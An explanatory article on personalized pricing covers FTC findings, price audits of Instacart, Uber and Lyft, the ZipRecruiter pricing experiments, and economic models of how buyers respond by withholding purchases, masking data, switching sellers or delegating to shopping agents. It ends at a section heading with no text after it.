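# How Buyers Respond to Personalized Prices, and Who Gains

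## What is personalized pricing, and how can buyers respond to it?

Under personalized pricing, a seller uses data about each buyer to charge different buyers different prices for the same good. Critics call this surveillance pricing. The two terms mostly describe the same thing, according to *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026), a guide by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group.

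The familiar alternative to personalized pricing is uniform pricing, in which all buyers are charged the same price at a given time. Everyone who buys a jar of jam at a supermarket this afternoon pays the price on the label, though that price may change next week. Dynamic prices change over time with demand and supply, as when a ride home costs more in the hour after a concert. Two strangers who request the same ride at the same moment may still get the same fare, so a dynamic price need not be personalized. Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, exclude a bar's happy hour from dynamic pricing because the bar announces it in advance and keeps to it however many people come.

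A shop personalizes its prices when it emails a discount code only to customers whose profiles suggest a tight budget. When the seller bases the price on the buyer's own past purchases or refusals, economists call this behavior-based pricing. For example, a ride-hailing app offers a discount on the next trip to someone who has not opened it for two months, but not to someone who rides every day. *Monopolistic personalized pricing with a data advantage and cross-market harm* (Matsushima, 2026) cites economic work on this practice going back to 1990. A price can be both dynamic and personalized, which makes the two hard for outsiders to tell apart.

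Who gains depends on willingness to pay, the highest price at which a buyer would still buy. Suppose a shop sells a film download that costs it nothing to supply. Ana would pay up to $10 and Ben up to $6. If the shop charges both the same price, it earns the most at $6, because both buy and it earns $12. At $10, only Ana would buy, and it would earn $10. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay, summed over purchases. At the $6 price it is $4, all of it Ana's. Adding the seller's profit gives total surplus. The table compares this case with one in which the shop knows exactly the most each buyer would pay, then repeats the comparison with Ben willing to pay only $4.

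| Ben would pay | Pricing | Ana pays | Ben pays | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Uniform | $6 | $6 | $12 | $4 | $16 |
| $6 | Personalized | $10 | $6 | $16 | $0 | $16 |
| $4 | Uniform | $10 | does not buy | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| $4 | Personalized | $10 | $4 | $14 | $0 | $14 |

In the upper half of the table, personalization only moves $4 from Ana to the shop, but in the lower half it creates a sale that uniform pricing would have lost. The shop keeps the whole gain there because it knows exactly what each buyer would pay. If it had to guess, and set prices of $9 and $3 to avoid losing a sale, it would earn $12 and the buyers would keep $2 between them. Whenever the shop personalizes, Ana pays less if it mistakes her for Ben, which gives her a motive that Ben lacks.

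### From data to a price

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has published the most detailed public account of the data. In July 2024 it ordered eight suppliers of pricing tools and advice to explain their products. In January 2025 its staff published initial findings based on documents from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey.

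Sellers use data that a buyer would expect, such as location, past purchases, birthday, device and language setting. They also track how far a visitor scrolls, where the mouse moves and what is left in the cart, and they can buy data from brokers. They use all this to make inferences about shoppers. In hypothetical examples from the FTC's staff, sorting products by lowest price first could suggest a tight budget, and choosing fast delivery for infant formula could suggest a rushed parent who cares less about price. Some tools combine the data into one profile, tied to a browser cookie or to the email address a shopper enters at checkout, so what a shopper taps on an in-store kiosk could affect the promotions they see months later.

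*Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (Bó, Chen and Hakimov, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could buy a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5. The researchers first paid a group of people a fixed fee to fill in two questionnaires and to say, for each price on a list, whether they would buy the ticket. The price at which a person switched from yes to no gave an estimate of their willingness to pay. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict willingness to pay from the questionnaire answers. New participants filled in one of the questionnaires, and the model's prediction determined the price each of them faced. One questionnaire asked about attitudes to financial risk, which are clearly relevant to buying a lottery ticket. The other asked people to rate film genres. These ratings can also help predict willingness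 to pay, because people who like horror tend to seek thrills, and thrill-seekers tend to like risk.

Shops can rarely ask customers the most they would pay, but they can see who buys at the price on offer, and they learn more by varying that price. From these records, a model can estimate q(p, x), the chance that a buyer with profile x will buy at price p. If the good costs c to supply, the seller picks the price that maximizes the expected profit, (p − c) × q(p, x). Suppose the good costs nothing to supply and a visitor has a 90% chance of buying at $6 and a 50% chance at $10. The seller would earn $5.40 on average at the lower price and $5.00 at the higher one, so it offers $6. For a visitor whose chances are 95% and 80%, the averages are $5.70 and $8.00, so it offers $10.

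Sellers can personalize pricing without changing a product's price tag for each shopper. The Consumer Federation of America's guide also counts showing a shopper a more expensive version of the product, and raising the list price for everyone before offering unequal discounts. The second practice matters a good deal for the evidence, because firms that deny personalizing their prices often say openly that they personalize their discounts.

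### How common is it?

The FTC's staff counted at least 250 clients of the intermediaries, among them grocers, clothing retailers, hardware stores, car rental companies and online casinos. That figure may overstate how many firms personalize prices, because it covers buyers of pricing or profiling tools, and some of those tools set one price per store. Several of the intermediaries objected to the suggestion that their products set prices for individuals. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who dissented from the release, thought the staff should have finished a fact-based report before publishing anything. He later became chairman. On October 28, 2026, the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to supply information on personalized pricing. Unlike the intermediaries, these companies deal with buyers directly, so their records could show which data went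 into a price and how often.

Researchers have also surveyed managers, though the evidence so far is weak. In an earlier version of their paper, Spann and colleagues report a survey of 71 pricing managers, 67.6% of whom worked for firms that use pricing algorithms for at least some products. Just over half of the firms fed past consumer behavior into the algorithm. Oddly, firms with algorithms were less likely than the others to tailor prices to individual customers, perhaps because most of the others sell to businesses. The researchers recruited through a professional network and their own LinkedIn accounts, so the percentages are a poor guide to sellers in general.

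In a price audit, many people look up the same item at the same time and compare prices. Three US organizations ran one in September 2025 on Instacart, a grocery delivery platform. Volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts and took screenshots. Of 437 participants, 193 sent in usable data. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that about 74% of the items appeared at more than one price, with an average gap of 13% between the lowest and the highest. At one Safeway in Washington, the price of a dozen eggs ranged from $3.99 to $4.79.

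Shoppers saw different prices for the same good at the same time, but these prices were probably not personalized. Age, race, gender and income did not explain who saw which price, and neither did previous use of Instacart in the tests that recorded it. Instacart said that it assigned shoppers to price tests at random and used no personal data, but that brands advertising on the platform may use behavioral data to decide on discounts. The audit averaged fewer than 40 usable shoppers per store, so it could have missed a modest effect of personal traits. Still, random assignment fits the data, and a seller would also use it to collect the purchase records that a pricing model needs. Instacart ended the tests in December 2025, according to AP's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

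Personalized pricing is harder to identify in ride-hailing because fares are also dynamic. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft fares in March and April 2026. Across 30 routes that they checked without booking, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%. In Phoenix, 18 people took screenshots of their fares for the same Uber trip within the same minute. The fares ranged from about $55 to $60 before discounts and from $41.21 to $56.96 after them.

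Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) denies that the company personalizes fares and disputes the study's comparison of them. It argues that screenshots are accurate only to the minute, while fares can change within seconds and the app holds a quoted fare for a while. Two phones side by side can report different pickup points, and dozens of people requesting the same route at once may look like a surge in demand. Uber adds that the gap between the highest and lowest price is very sensitive to outliers. Consumer Reports did revise its published median gap, originally 49.8%, after removing the prices of a volunteer who had mistakenly looked up pre-booked rides. In the partial data that Uber received, more than 80% of undiscounted fares were within 5% of the median for their route.

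Uber's objections seriously weaken the evidence from undiscounted fares, but they do much less to explain the discounts. Both companies acknowledge using personal data to decide who gets a promotion. Such a discount changes what one buyer pays relative to another, so it is personalized pricing whatever the company calls it. This acknowledgment is better evidence than the 42.4% figure because it doesn't depend on inference.

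Audits of this kind record the prices shoppers are quoted, but not the data the seller used to set them. Two shoppers may see different prices because of a random price test, a few seconds' delay, a GPS error or their profiles. To isolate the effect of the profile, an auditor would have to vary one trait, hold the rest fixed and repeat the comparison until chance differences averaged out. Equal prices are also weak evidence that a seller doesn't personalize. An account that a volunteer opens on the day of the test has no purchase history for the seller to use, and a volunteer who stops before paying may get a coupon the following week, after the audit has stopped recording prices.

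### Do buyers know?

Buyers who don't know that prices vary with personal data have no reason to respond. Researchers usually cite an old figure for how many consumers know. According to Bó and colleagues, 44% of consumers in a 2018 European Commission survey knew about personalized pricing and said they understood how it worked. A similar share believed that it brought them discounts.

The newest evidence is from the United States and gives no comparable percentage. Lake Research Partners' *Key Findings from Focus Groups on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) summarizes three online groups from April 2026. Some participants recognized dynamic pricing from flights, hotels and ride apps, but virtually no one knew of prices based on personal data. *Economic Liberties Unveils New Focus Group Research*, from the American Economic Liberties Project, which sponsored the groups, adds that many assumed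 something like this was already happening. Three groups convened for a campaigning organization cannot represent a population, but it is believable that people suspect prices differ between buyers and cannot say why. Ferguson, however, said in August 2026 that consumers expect a listed price to be the one everyone else sees, according to Durbin's *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026).

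### Four responses

Suspicion is enough for some responses and nowhere near enough for others.

**Withholding** means refusing or delaying a worthwhile purchase to get a lower price later. If Ana values the film at $10 and sees it at $8, she gives up $2 of surplus today by walking away. She gains overall only if her refusal lowers later prices by more than $2 in total. So she has to know that the seller will recognize her when she returns and will interpret her refusal as a sign of low willingness to pay. She also needs some idea of how large the later discount will be and when it will come. Economists call buyers who consider these effects strategic and those who ignore them naive.

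**Masking** means hiding or falsifying the data from which a seller infers willingness to pay. Bó and colleagues mention deleting cookies and private browsing as ways to hide data, and using a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, as a way to falsify it. A buyer who hides data needs to know which data the seller uses and what it charges visitors it knows nothing about. That price may be higher, in which case a thrifty buyer does better by not hiding. A buyer who falsifies data must also know which false information lowers the price. It is feasible to guess which country gets lower prices, but much harder to guess how liking horror films affects the price of a lottery ticket.

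Buyers can also fail to hide without noticing. Deleting a cookie does little if the shopper enters their usual email address at checkout. After the ride-hailing audit, Uber told Consumer Reports that it had used the anonymized test data to re-identify the volunteers and find the prices they saw.

**Leaving the seller** requires the least knowledge of the pricing model. A buyer only has to find a better offer elsewhere or dislike the practice enough to go without. Finding a better offer requires a rival whose price the buyer can compare. Consumer Reports estimates that Uber and Lyft together hold roughly 95% of the US ride-hailing market. Both companies personalize discounts, so a rider who switches from one to the other still faces personalized pricing.

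**Delegating** means handing the purchase to a shopping agent, an AI system that searches, chooses, negotiates or buys for a person. The buyer no longer needs to understand the seller's pricing model, but does need to know whether the agent's operator earns money from particular sellers and what the agent reveals while it searches or bargains. An agent told to spend up to $400 holds the number that the pricing model is built to estimate, which is the most the buyer will pay. A seller may be able to infer that limit from the agent's queries and counteroffers even if no one chose to disclose it, a problem known as preference leakage.

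## Who gains from personalized prices if buyers do not react?

Buyers who accept any price up to their willingness to pay, and do not try to influence it, can be better or worse off under personalized pricing than under uniform pricing. The outcome depends on how finely the seller can tell buyers apart and on who else is selling. This is the baseline for judging how withholding, masking, leaving or delegating affects buyers.

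### A one-period example

Suppose a seller meets each buyer once and the good costs nothing to supply. 60% of buyers would pay up to 10 for it, and the other 40% would pay up to 4. At a uniform price of 4, the seller sells to everyone and earns 4 per buyer. At a price of 10, it sells only to the 60% but earns 6 averaged over all buyers, so it charges 10. Everyone who buys pays the most they would have paid, so consumer surplus is zero.

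A seller that knows each buyer's willingness to pay charges 10 to the high-value buyers and 4 to the rest. It earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 per buyer, and consumer surplus is still zero.

Buyers can do better if the seller's data are cruder. Suppose the data only sort buyers into two groups. Group A contains all the low-value buyers and 4/9 of the high-value ones. Group B contains the remaining high-value buyers, who pay 10. High-value buyers make up 40% of group A, so the seller earns 4 per member there whether it charges 4 and sells to everyone or charges 10 and sells only to the high-value buyers. If it charges 4, its profit across both groups averages 6 per buyer, the same as with no data. The high-value buyers in group A then pay 4 for something worth 10 to them, and their gain averages 1.6 over all buyers.

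| Pricing | High-value buyers pay | Low-value buyers pay | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 | do not buy | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Perfectly personalized | 10 | 4 | 7.6 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Two groups | 4 in group A, 10 in group B | 4 | 6 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

The tie in group A isn't essential. If the group contains 40% of the high-value buyers instead of 4/9, the seller strictly prefers to charge 4 there. It then earns 6.16 per buyer, and buyers keep 1.44.

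*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proves that for any division of surplus within three limits, there is a way of grouping buyers that produces it. Consumer surplus cannot be negative, because nobody has to buy. Profit cannot fall below what the best uniform price earns, because the seller can always ignore its data. The sum of the two cannot exceed the surplus generated when everyone who values the good above its cost gets it. On a graph of profit against consumer surplus, the possible outcomes fill a triangle. The three rows of the example's table are its corners.

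Personalized prices cannot hurt buyers in this market because a uniform price already gives them the worst possible outcome, though they can hurt buyers in other markets, as the example of Ana's film download showed.

The grouping that is best for buyers also exists when there are many levels of willingness to pay. Bergemann and colleagues build this grouping by putting everyone at the lowest level into a first group, along with the same fraction of buyers from every higher level. They choose the fraction so that the seller earns the same profit from this group at the lowest price as at the old uniform price. The remaining buyers are still in their original proportions, so the procedure repeats from the next level up until it reaches the uniform price. Nobody then pays more than before, every worthwhile sale takes place, and profit is unchanged, so buyers get the whole gain.

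A seller that holds its own data has no reason to limit itself to this grouping. A company that sells data to sellers doesn't either, since it earns more by selling as much information as possible. The grouping would suit a data holder that gave information away to help consumers, perhaps under pressure from a regulator.

### Field experiments at ZipRecruiter

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) used data from ZipRecruiter to study where a real seller ends up in the triangle. ZipRecruiter is a website where employers pay a monthly fee to find job candidates. The buyers were businesses, most of which had fewer than 50 employees and were looking to fill one to three jobs.

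For a month in 2015, researchers randomly assigned 7,867 of ZipRecruiter's prospective customers to one of ten monthly prices between $19 and $399. Doubling the standard price of $99 to $199 reduced the share who signed up by only a quarter, so ZipRecruiter had been charging far too little to maximize its profit.

Each employer had already answered questions about its business and the job it wanted to fill. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of these items into 133 yes-or-no variables, x, and estimated the chance that an employer would buy at price p as

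q(p, x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a(x) + b(x)p))).

Here a(x) measures how much an employer with those answers wants the service, and b(x), normally negative, measures how strongly price deters that employer. With so many variables, a model can easily fit noise, so the researchers used a method that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They estimated the model 100 times with different random weights on the employers, then looked for the prices that earned the most on average across the 100 estimates. Serving another customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so they used revenue to measure profit.

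| Pricing | Monthly price | Expected revenue per prospect | Consumer surplus per prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best uniform price | $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalized | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalized with a cap | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Compared with the best uniform price, personalization without a cap raises profit by 19% and lowers consumer surplus by 25%. (The abstract of Dubé and Misra's working paper, last revised in June 2026, still gives the fall in consumer surplus as 23%.) Buyers lose about $24 per prospect while the seller gains less than $8, so total surplus falls. Yet 63% of the employers would pay less than $327, and a minority with a high willingness to pay bears the whole loss.

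The estimates with a price cap deserve more attention than these headline figures. About a quarter of the recommended prices were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, so the model had to extrapolate. ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to charge more than $499. With that cap, profit still rises by 8%, but consumer surplus falls by only 2%, and total surplus rises slightly. Nearly all of the estimated harm to buyers therefore comes from prices above $499, which were outside the experiment's range and which the company was unlikely to charge.

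A second experiment later that year tested the capped prices on about 5,300 new prospects. Some saw $99, some $249, and the rest a personalized price. Revenue per prospect was $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalized prices, close to the model's predictions of $38.37 and $41.05. Revenue was 10% higher with personalized prices than at $249, but the difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.069). The experiment supports the demand model well and the profitability of personalization fairly well, but the 19% gain remains a prediction.

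The finding that most customers pay less also depends on the comparison with $327. ZipRecruiter actually raised its price to $249. The median personalized price was $277, so at least half of the employers in the first experiment would have paid more under personalization than at $249. Capped personalization lowers consumer surplus by 11% compared with the $249 price. No employer in that experiment would have paid less than the original $99.

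Dubé and Misra point out that the buyers who gain tend to be smaller firms, which may matter to readers who care about more than total consumer surplus. Replacing the ordinary average of consumer surplus with a geometric mean, which gives more weight to buyers with little surplus, makes uncapped personalization 1% better than the $327 price. A harmonic mean, which gives those buyers even more weight, makes it 39% better.

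### More data, better data

Buyers do not always lose more as the seller learns more about them. Dubé and Misra give an example with six buyers who would pay $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6 for a good that costs almost nothing. The best uniform price is $4, which leaves buyers a total surplus of $3. If the seller can pick out the $1 buyer, it charges that buyer $1 and the others still pay $4, so consumer surplus stays at $3. If it can also pick out the $2 and $3 buyers as a pair, it charges them $2 each, and consumer surplus rises to $4. If it can identify every buyer, consumer surplus falls to zero.

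They found the same unevenness at ZipRecruiter. They sorted the employers' answers into six categories and simulated 62 combinations that the seller might be allowed to use. Every combination left buyers with less surplus than the best uniform price did, and the one that was best for buyers preserved 87% of that surplus. But taking data away from the seller sometimes made buyers worse off. A seller that could use only the answers about job benefits left buyers almost $1 less per prospect than one that also knew the type of company and the number of openings. A privacy rule that removes a few variables from a pricing model could therefore hurt the buyers it is meant to protect, although banning all of them would have helped buyers as a group in this case.

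Shiller (2020) estimated that Netflix's gain from personalizing its subscription price would have depended heavily on the data it used. Demographic data alone would have raised profit by 0.25%, and web-browsing histories by 12.99%. These gains are simulated, like the 19% at ZipRecruiter, and in Shiller's case no one later charged the prices. In his simulations, two rules against price gouging improved consumer surplus modestly at best. The gap between the two kinds of data matters more for buyers' responses, because people can change their browsing much more easily than their age or income.

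### When sellers compete

Dubé and Misra treat ZipRecruiter as a monopolist. When sellers compete, each can use its data to offer discounts to its rivals' customers.

*Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) starts from a classic model by Thisse and Vives (1988). Two shops stand at opposite ends of a street of length 1, with buyers spread evenly between them. Supplying the good costs nothing, and a buyer's willingness to pay at a shop falls by the distance to it. Under uniform pricing, both shops charge 1. Under personalized pricing, each shop can charge each buyer a different price. A buyer who lives a fifth of the way along the street values the nearer shop's product by 0.6 more than the other's. The farther shop would cut its price to zero to win her, so the nearer shop can charge her only 0.6. A buyer in the middle pays nothing, and only buyers right next to a shop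 still pay 1. The average price falls from 1 to 0.5.

Personalized prices make some buyers worse off if more buyers live near the middle of the street. Competition for the buyers in the middle keeps the uniform price below 1 but doesn't change the personalized prices, so people who live close to a shop pay more under personalization. Rhodes and Zhou extend the analysis to any number of firms and many patterns of taste. They show that buyers as a group still gain, and firms lose, as long as everyone would have bought something under uniform pricing.

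If uniform prices keep enough people out of the market, the result can reverse. When firms compete with personalized prices, a buyer gets the surplus she would get from buying her second-favorite product at cost. If that product is worth less to her than it costs to make, she gets no surplus, because her favorite seller has no effective rival and can charge her full willingness to pay. High production costs put more buyers in this position. They also hurt buyers because competing firms pass on all of a cost increase when they personalize prices, but usually absorb part of it when they charge everyone the same price.

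Personalized prices can hurt buyers even when uniform pricing excludes a fairly small share of consumers from the market. In one of Rhodes and Zhou's numerical examples, with two firms and normally distributed valuations, firms gain from personalization once uniform pricing excludes about 15% of consumers, and buyers lose once it excludes about 24%. Between those points both gain, because personalization brings new buyers into the market. With two other distributions, buyers begin to lose at about 18% and 29%. The number of firms needed to keep buyers from losing varies even more. At one fixed level of cost, buyers lose with fewer than three firms in one example and with fewer than seven in another.

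These thresholds would be hard to apply to a real market. A firm knows how many visitors leave without buying, but some of them may have bought from a rival, and only people who buy from nobody count as excluded.

Competition protects buyers less reliably when only some firms have the data to personalize prices. Rhodes and Zhou find that buyers can be worse off in this case than if every firm personalized or none did. When costs are low, a firm with data can win buyers who would have been happier with a rival's product, and a rival without data cannot target discounts at those buyers. In such a market, forcing the firm with data to share it or to stop personalizing could help buyers.

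Rhodes and Zhou also assume that firms know exactly what each buyer would pay for every product. Real firms make mistakes, and buyers benefit from some of them. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms selling identical goods, each with an algorithm that decides who gets a discount. Suppose each algorithm mistakenly offers the discount to 20% of the buyers who would pay full price. If the mistakes are independent, 36% of these buyers get at least one discount offer. If both firms use the same algorithm, only 20% do.

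Jo and colleagues prove that, in their model, consumers are always worse off when competing firms' algorithms make more correlated errors. Firms may prefer a less accurate algorithm if its errors match a competitor's more closely. Retailers that buy their pricing tools from the same intermediary, or train their models on the same data, could end up with correlated errors without talking to each other.

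### Personalized rankings with uniform prices

Personalization can also raise prices when every shopper sees the same price for a given product. In *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), Qiu, Huang and colleagues simulated a marketplace in which learning algorithms set sellers' prices and the platform chooses the order in which shoppers see the products. Looking at each product takes effort, so shoppers start at the top and stop when more searching no longer seems worthwhile.

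A seller that cuts its price can move up the list for every shopper if the platform shows everyone the same ranking. When the platform instead ranks products by how well they suit each shopper, a price cut does less to change who sees the product, and pricing algorithms learn to charge more. *AI-Driven Personalized Pricing May Not Help Consumers*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the study, reports that unpersonalized rankings led to significantly lower prices and greater consumer welfare. Shoppers can lose more from higher prices than they gain from finding a more suitable product.

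Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) observed that benefit when they analyzed a large randomized experiment at an online retailer, where personalized rankings led consumers to search more and buy more. The price increase, however, comes from a simulation, and its size in a real marketplace would depend on how much sellers rely on a high ranking to find customers.

### What the estimates assume about buyers

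Dubé and Misra state their main assumption, that employers described themselves truthfully, and give three reasons to believe it. An employer had to register before seeing a price, so few would discover that prices differed. A false description would have attracted less suitable candidates. The pricing model had 133 variables, so no employer could have worked out which answers would lower its price.

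These are good reasons at ZipRecruiter, but they don't all apply to other sellers. A false description spoils the service at ZipRecruiter, whereas a streaming subscriber can watch the same films whatever websites they have visited. Dubé and Misra also leave out any backlash from customers who think the prices are unfair, which they expect to be a bigger problem in consumer markets.

They also treat an employer's refusal to buy as evidence that the price was too high, which is reasonable if the employer doesn't expect a better offer later. But a buyer who expects one may refuse a price they would otherwise accept, and a seller that trains its model on such refusals will underestimate what people would pay.

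Buyers in Rhodes and Zhou's model cannot mislead anyone, because the firms already know their valuations. Bergemann and colleagues consider in a footnote whether buyers might lie. The grouping that is best for buyers has to give different prices to people with the same willingness to pay, so some of them would gain by lying to whoever does the grouping. In the one-period example, a high-value buyer who tells the truth has a 4/9 chance of getting the low price, while one who successfully poses as a low-value buyer is certain to get it. But if enough high-value buyers lie that half of them end up in group A, the seller earns 3 per buyer in the market by charging that group 10 and only 2.8 by charging it 4. The seller then raises the price to 10, and the low-value buyers stop buying.

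## Why would a buyer refuse a price worth paying?

Whether a buyer gains by refusing depends on how the seller responds. If the seller knows that high-value buyers may refuse in order to pass as low-value ones, it will treat a refusal as weaker evidence that the buyer's value is low, and it may also change its first price.

### The same buyers, twice

In the earlier market, 60% of buyers would pay up to 10 and the other 40% up to 4. Each buyer now visits twice, wants one unit each time and values it equally on both visits. The good still costs nothing to supply, and money on the second visit counts as much as money on the first.

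If the seller cannot recognize returning buyers, it faces the one-period problem twice. It charges 10 each time and earns 6 + 6 = 12 per buyer, leaving buyers with no surplus.

Now suppose the seller can see who bought on the first visit, and buyers are naive. It charges 10 on the first visit, and only the high-value buyers buy, which identifies them. On the second visit it charges them 10 again and everyone else 4. It earns 6 on the first visit and 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 on the second, or 13.6 in total. Consumer surplus is still zero.

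A strategic high-value buyer would refuse to buy at 10, because buying gains her nothing today and guarantees a price of 10 next time. If she refuses and the seller then offers her 4, she gains 6. But if every high-value buyer refuses, the seller learns nothing from a refusal. It faces the same mix of buyers as at the start, so it charges 10 again and nobody gets the discount.

The outcome lies between these extremes. If 4/9 of the high-value buyers refuse, the group that refused has the same mix of buyers as group A in the one-period example, although here the buyers sorted themselves into it. The seller then earns the same from this group by charging 4 as by charging 10. If fewer than 4/9 refused, the seller would offer 4 to everyone who had refused, and every high-value buyer would then want to refuse, so at least 4/9 of them must refuse.

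So at a first price of 10, at most 5/9 of the high-value buyers, or a third of all buyers, buy. If that many buy, the seller earns 3.33 on the first visit. On the second visit, it earns another 3.33 from these buyers by charging them 10, and 2.67 from everyone else, whether it charges them 10 or 4. The total is at most 9.33.

The seller earns less with a first price between 4 and 10. At a first price of 7, for example, a high-value buyer gains 3 by buying. The seller offers 4 to half of those who refuse, so refusing also gains her 3 on average, and again 5/9 of high-value buyers buy. The seller earns 7/3 on the first visit and 6 on the second, for a total of 8.33.

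The seller does best by charging 4 first. A high-value buyer gains 6 by accepting, which is as much as she could gain by waiting, so everyone buys. The seller learns nothing and charges everyone 10 on the second visit. Averaged over all buyers, the seller earns 4 + 6 = 10, and the high-value buyers' gains of 6 each come to 3.6. Total surplus is 13.6, the same as with naive buyers, but 3.6 now goes to the buyers instead of the seller. The seller would have earned 2 more if it could not track buyers at all.

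This gain to buyers depends on the share of them who value the product highly. The table shows the results of the same reasoning for two other shares, using the general solution in Taylor's *Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information* (2004).

| High-value share | Measure | No tracking | Tracking, naive buyers | Tracking, strategic buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Profit | 8 | 8.8 | 8 |
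| 30% | Consumer surplus | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 60% | Profit | 12 | 13.6 | 10 |
| 60% | Consumer surplus | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 80% | Profit | 16 | 16.8 | 14.67 |
| 80% | Consumer surplus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When 30% of buyers are high-value, a seller who doesn't track buyers charges 4 on both visits. A seller who tracks naive buyers charges them 10 on the first visit to find out who will pay it, and they lose their entire surplus of 3.6. Strategic buyers keep that surplus because none of them would buy at a first price of 10.

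When 80% of buyers are high-value, withholding costs the seller 1.33 and benefits no one. One in six high-value buyers refuses the first price of 10, but enough others accept that the seller still prefers 10 to 4, so nobody gets a discount. The seller switches from 4 to 10 when the high-value share passes 64%, not far above the 60% in the main example.

The 80% case also depends on implausibly good coordination. At a price of 10, each high-value buyer gains nothing whether she buys or not, yet exactly one in six has to refuse. The 60% case requires less coordination because every buyer accepts the low first price, but the seller has to believe that many of them would refuse a higher one.

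### If the seller could keep a promise

At 60%, the seller does worse because it can't keep itself from using what it learns. If it could make a binding promise before the first visit to charge everyone 10 on the second, high-value buyers would have no reason to refuse, and it would earn 12 again. Economists call the ability to make such a promise "commitment."

Acquisti and Varian (2001), in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, ask whether a seller who can commit to future prices could do even better by making them depend on what the buyer did before. The only promising plan has high-value buyers buying twice and low-value buyers once. A low-value buyer pays at most 4 for her single unit. A high-value buyer could also buy just one unit at that price and keep 10 − 4 = 6, so buying twice must leave her at least 6. Two units are worth 20 to her, so she pays at most 14 in total. The seller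 earns 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10.

The same holds for any numbers. If a share π of buyers has the high value H and the rest have the low value L, the plan earns πH + L. Always charging H earns 2πH, and always charging L earns 2L. The plan's revenue is halfway between these two amounts, so it can never exceed the larger one. In the example, the plan earns 10, halfway between 12 and 8.

Acquisti and Varian found it disconcerting that a seller could not profit from using purchase histories, since sellers had invested many millions of dollars in systems for recording what customers bought. Their proof assumes a single seller, strategic buyers and a good that is worth the same to a buyer on both visits. Relaxing any of these assumptions can make using purchase histories profitable.

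Suppose first that a share m of buyers is naive. The seller charges 10, then offers 4 to anyone who refused. Strategic buyers wait for the 4, and naive high-value buyers pay 10 twice. Revenue is 4 + 9.6m, which exceeds 12 only if more than 5/6 of buyers are naive. Strategic high-value buyers benefit if the price would otherwise always be 10, because they get one unit at 4. The presence of naive buyers can hurt them if the price would otherwise always be 4.

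The seller can also make the second purchase worth more, for instance by storing a customer's address and payment details. Suppose high-value buyers would pay 6 the first time and 10 the second, and low-value buyers would pay 4 both times. A shop that charges new customers 4 and returning customers 10 earns 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. Serving only the high-value buyers would earn 0.6 × 16 = 9.6, and serving everyone at 4 would earn 8. Using the purchase history raises profit only if high-value buyers value the improvement more than low-value buyers do.

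Competing sellers also offer such services, and when they do, they always charge new and returning customers different prices. If the good costs 5 to supply and even the least interested buyer values the extra service at 2, they may charge 4 on the first visit and 6 on the second. Buyers pay more once they are attached to a shop, but over both visits they pay only what the goods cost to supply.

It is hard for a seller to commit to not using its records of past sales. Acquisti and Varian suggest that a seller can do so by posting its prices publicly. It could also avoid keeping the records. *Conditional Recall* (2025) gives the example of a pharmacist who sees the same customer every day. Forgetting past sales can take the place of a promise not to use them. A written privacy policy is a weaker commitment. The web retailer Toysmart had promised never to share its customer data, but when it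 went bankrupt in 2000, its creditors regarded its customer list as one of its most valuable assets. Taylor recounts that only a legal challenge by the FTC prevented the list from being sold.

### Selling the customer list

Taylor's model has two firms with different products. The first can sell the second a list of who bought and who refused. Buyers who value one product highly are more likely to value the other highly. Each buyer knows from the start how much she values each product.

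Suppose half of all buyers each have a 70% chance of valuing any given product at 10, and otherwise value it at 4. The other half value both products at 4. This means 35% of buyers value a given product at 10. Without a list, each firm charges 4, because that earns 4 per buyer and charging 10 would earn only 3.5. Consumer surplus then averages 4.2 per buyer across the two products.

If buyers are naive, the first firm charges 10. It gives up 0.5 in revenue but gets a list that separates the 35% who bought from the 65% who didn't. The second firm can then charge the first group 10 and the second group 4, which raises its revenue from 4 to 5.05. The list is worth that extra 1.05, and the first firm collects all of it because Taylor assumes it can set the list's price. Consumer surplus falls to 0.63. Total surplus falls from 12.2 to 9.18 because the first firm now turns most buyers away to find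 out who will pay 10.

If buyers expect the first firm to sell the list, many of those who value both products at 10 would refuse a first price of 10. Taylor proves that so many refuse that the list becomes worthless. The first firm goes back to charging 4, and buyers keep the whole 4.2.

A firm that faces strategic buyers would therefore want to make a binding promise of confidentiality, but such a promise does not always help buyers. In the two-visit example with 60% high-value buyers, it would raise the first price from 4 to 10 and cost buyers 3.6. In the 80% case, it would cost them nothing and prevent the wasted refusals. The seller gains from privacy in both cases, so a seller's support for a privacy rule is poor evidence that the rule is good for buyers.

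### The ratchet effect

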